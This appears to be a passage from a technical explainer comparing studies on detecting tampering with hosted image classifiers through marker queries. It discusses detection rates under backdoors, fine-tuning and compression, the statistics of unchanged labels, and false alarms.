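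### Why did the sensitive samples fail?

At a rate of 0.01%, only two or three labels changed in 22,500 tests, fewer than for ordinary images. This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who reported a detection rate of more than 99.95%.

Neither the output format nor the number of markers explains the gap. Both papers' figures use only the top label, and at a flip rate of 0.01%, ten markers would detect the change only about once in a thousand attempts. More detailed output does improve detection. In He and colleagues' backdoor test, one marker missed the change in 5.93% of trials when the service returned only a label, in 0.43% when it also returned the top probability to two decimal places, and in none when it returned the top three labels.

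The main difference is in the attacks. He et al. list how many ordinary images an owner would need to detect each of their modified networks. Under the query formula, these counts imply that the backdoor flipped the labels of about 22% of ordinary images, the two stop-sign attacks 5% and 6%, and compression 4%. The rate for Hoque et al.'s fine-tuned models was 0.24%. He et al. therefore detected changes that flipped between 15 and 90 times as many ordinary labels, and they didn't test plain fine-tuning.

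How Hoque and colleagues made the sensitive samples may also matter. They describe the method as maximising the gradient of a sum of log-probabilities for a fixed set of classes. That gradient can be large even when the classifier is confident and the image is far from any boundary. For example, suppose only classes 3 and 5 are plausible for two images, and the gradient is that of class 3's log-probability. If the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 on the first image, the gradients for the two logits are 0.5 and −0.5, and their squares add up to 0.5. If it gives class 3 a probability of 0.01 on the second, the gradients are 0.99 and −0.99, and their squares add up to 1.96. The second image has the larger gradient, but a slight change to the last layer won't flip its label.

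Sensitive samples did much better than ordinary images in Hoque and colleagues' tests of backdoors and of attacks on a single image, which are closer to the attacks that He and colleagues used. The two groups' results on compression are harder to reconcile. He and colleagues' markers needed less than a tenth as many queries as ordinary images to detect compression, but in Hoque and colleagues' tests, quantization and pruning flipped slightly fewer sensitive samples than ordinary images. Differences in the networks, the code or the compression itself could explain this. For an owner worried about light fine-tuning, Hoque and colleagues' result is more relevant, and it favours markers for which the classifier's top two classes are nearly tied.

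### When every marker keeps its label

An owner who sees only labels cannot distinguish two models that give the same label to every possible input, however different their weights are. In practice, the owner can test only a tiny share of inputs, so changes that alter some labels can also go undetected. When Le Merrer and Trédan set all the MLP's weights below 0.004 to zero, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, so at least two test labels must have changed. However, none of their 100 weight-noise markers or 100 random test images changed label.

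If 459 randomly chosen test images all keep their labels, the formula gives the owner 99% confidence that the flip rate on such images is below 1%. A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 changed labels in 10,000 images. The test also doesn't cover other kinds of images, such as those with a backdoor's trigger.

Some alarms may be false. Le Merrer and Trédan rule this out because an unchanged network always gives the same output, and He et al. give the same reason. But different chips and software can round the same calculation slightly differently, and this is most likely to change the predicted class when an input is very close to a tie between classes. An owner should therefore run the markers on the host's system while the model is known to be intact, and discard any that don't give the expected output.

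A dishonest host that recognises the markers can defeat the check.

### A flipped marker doesn't reveal intent

In Hoque and colleagues' tests, the attack that redirected one chosen image flipped 18.95% of SDBF markers and 13.19% of IBSF markers. Fine-tuning the last layer flipped 21.36% of SDBF markers and 15.47% of IBSF markers. The single-image attack and quantization flipped almost the same share of sensitive samples, 18.88% and 18.76%.

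An owner who judged intent by these flip rates would therefore suspect ordinary fine-tuning more than a deliberate attack. If a label changes, the owner has reason to ask the host for its update records and compare them with the updates the owner authorised. If the records don't account for the change, the owner can restore the original model without first working out why it was modified.
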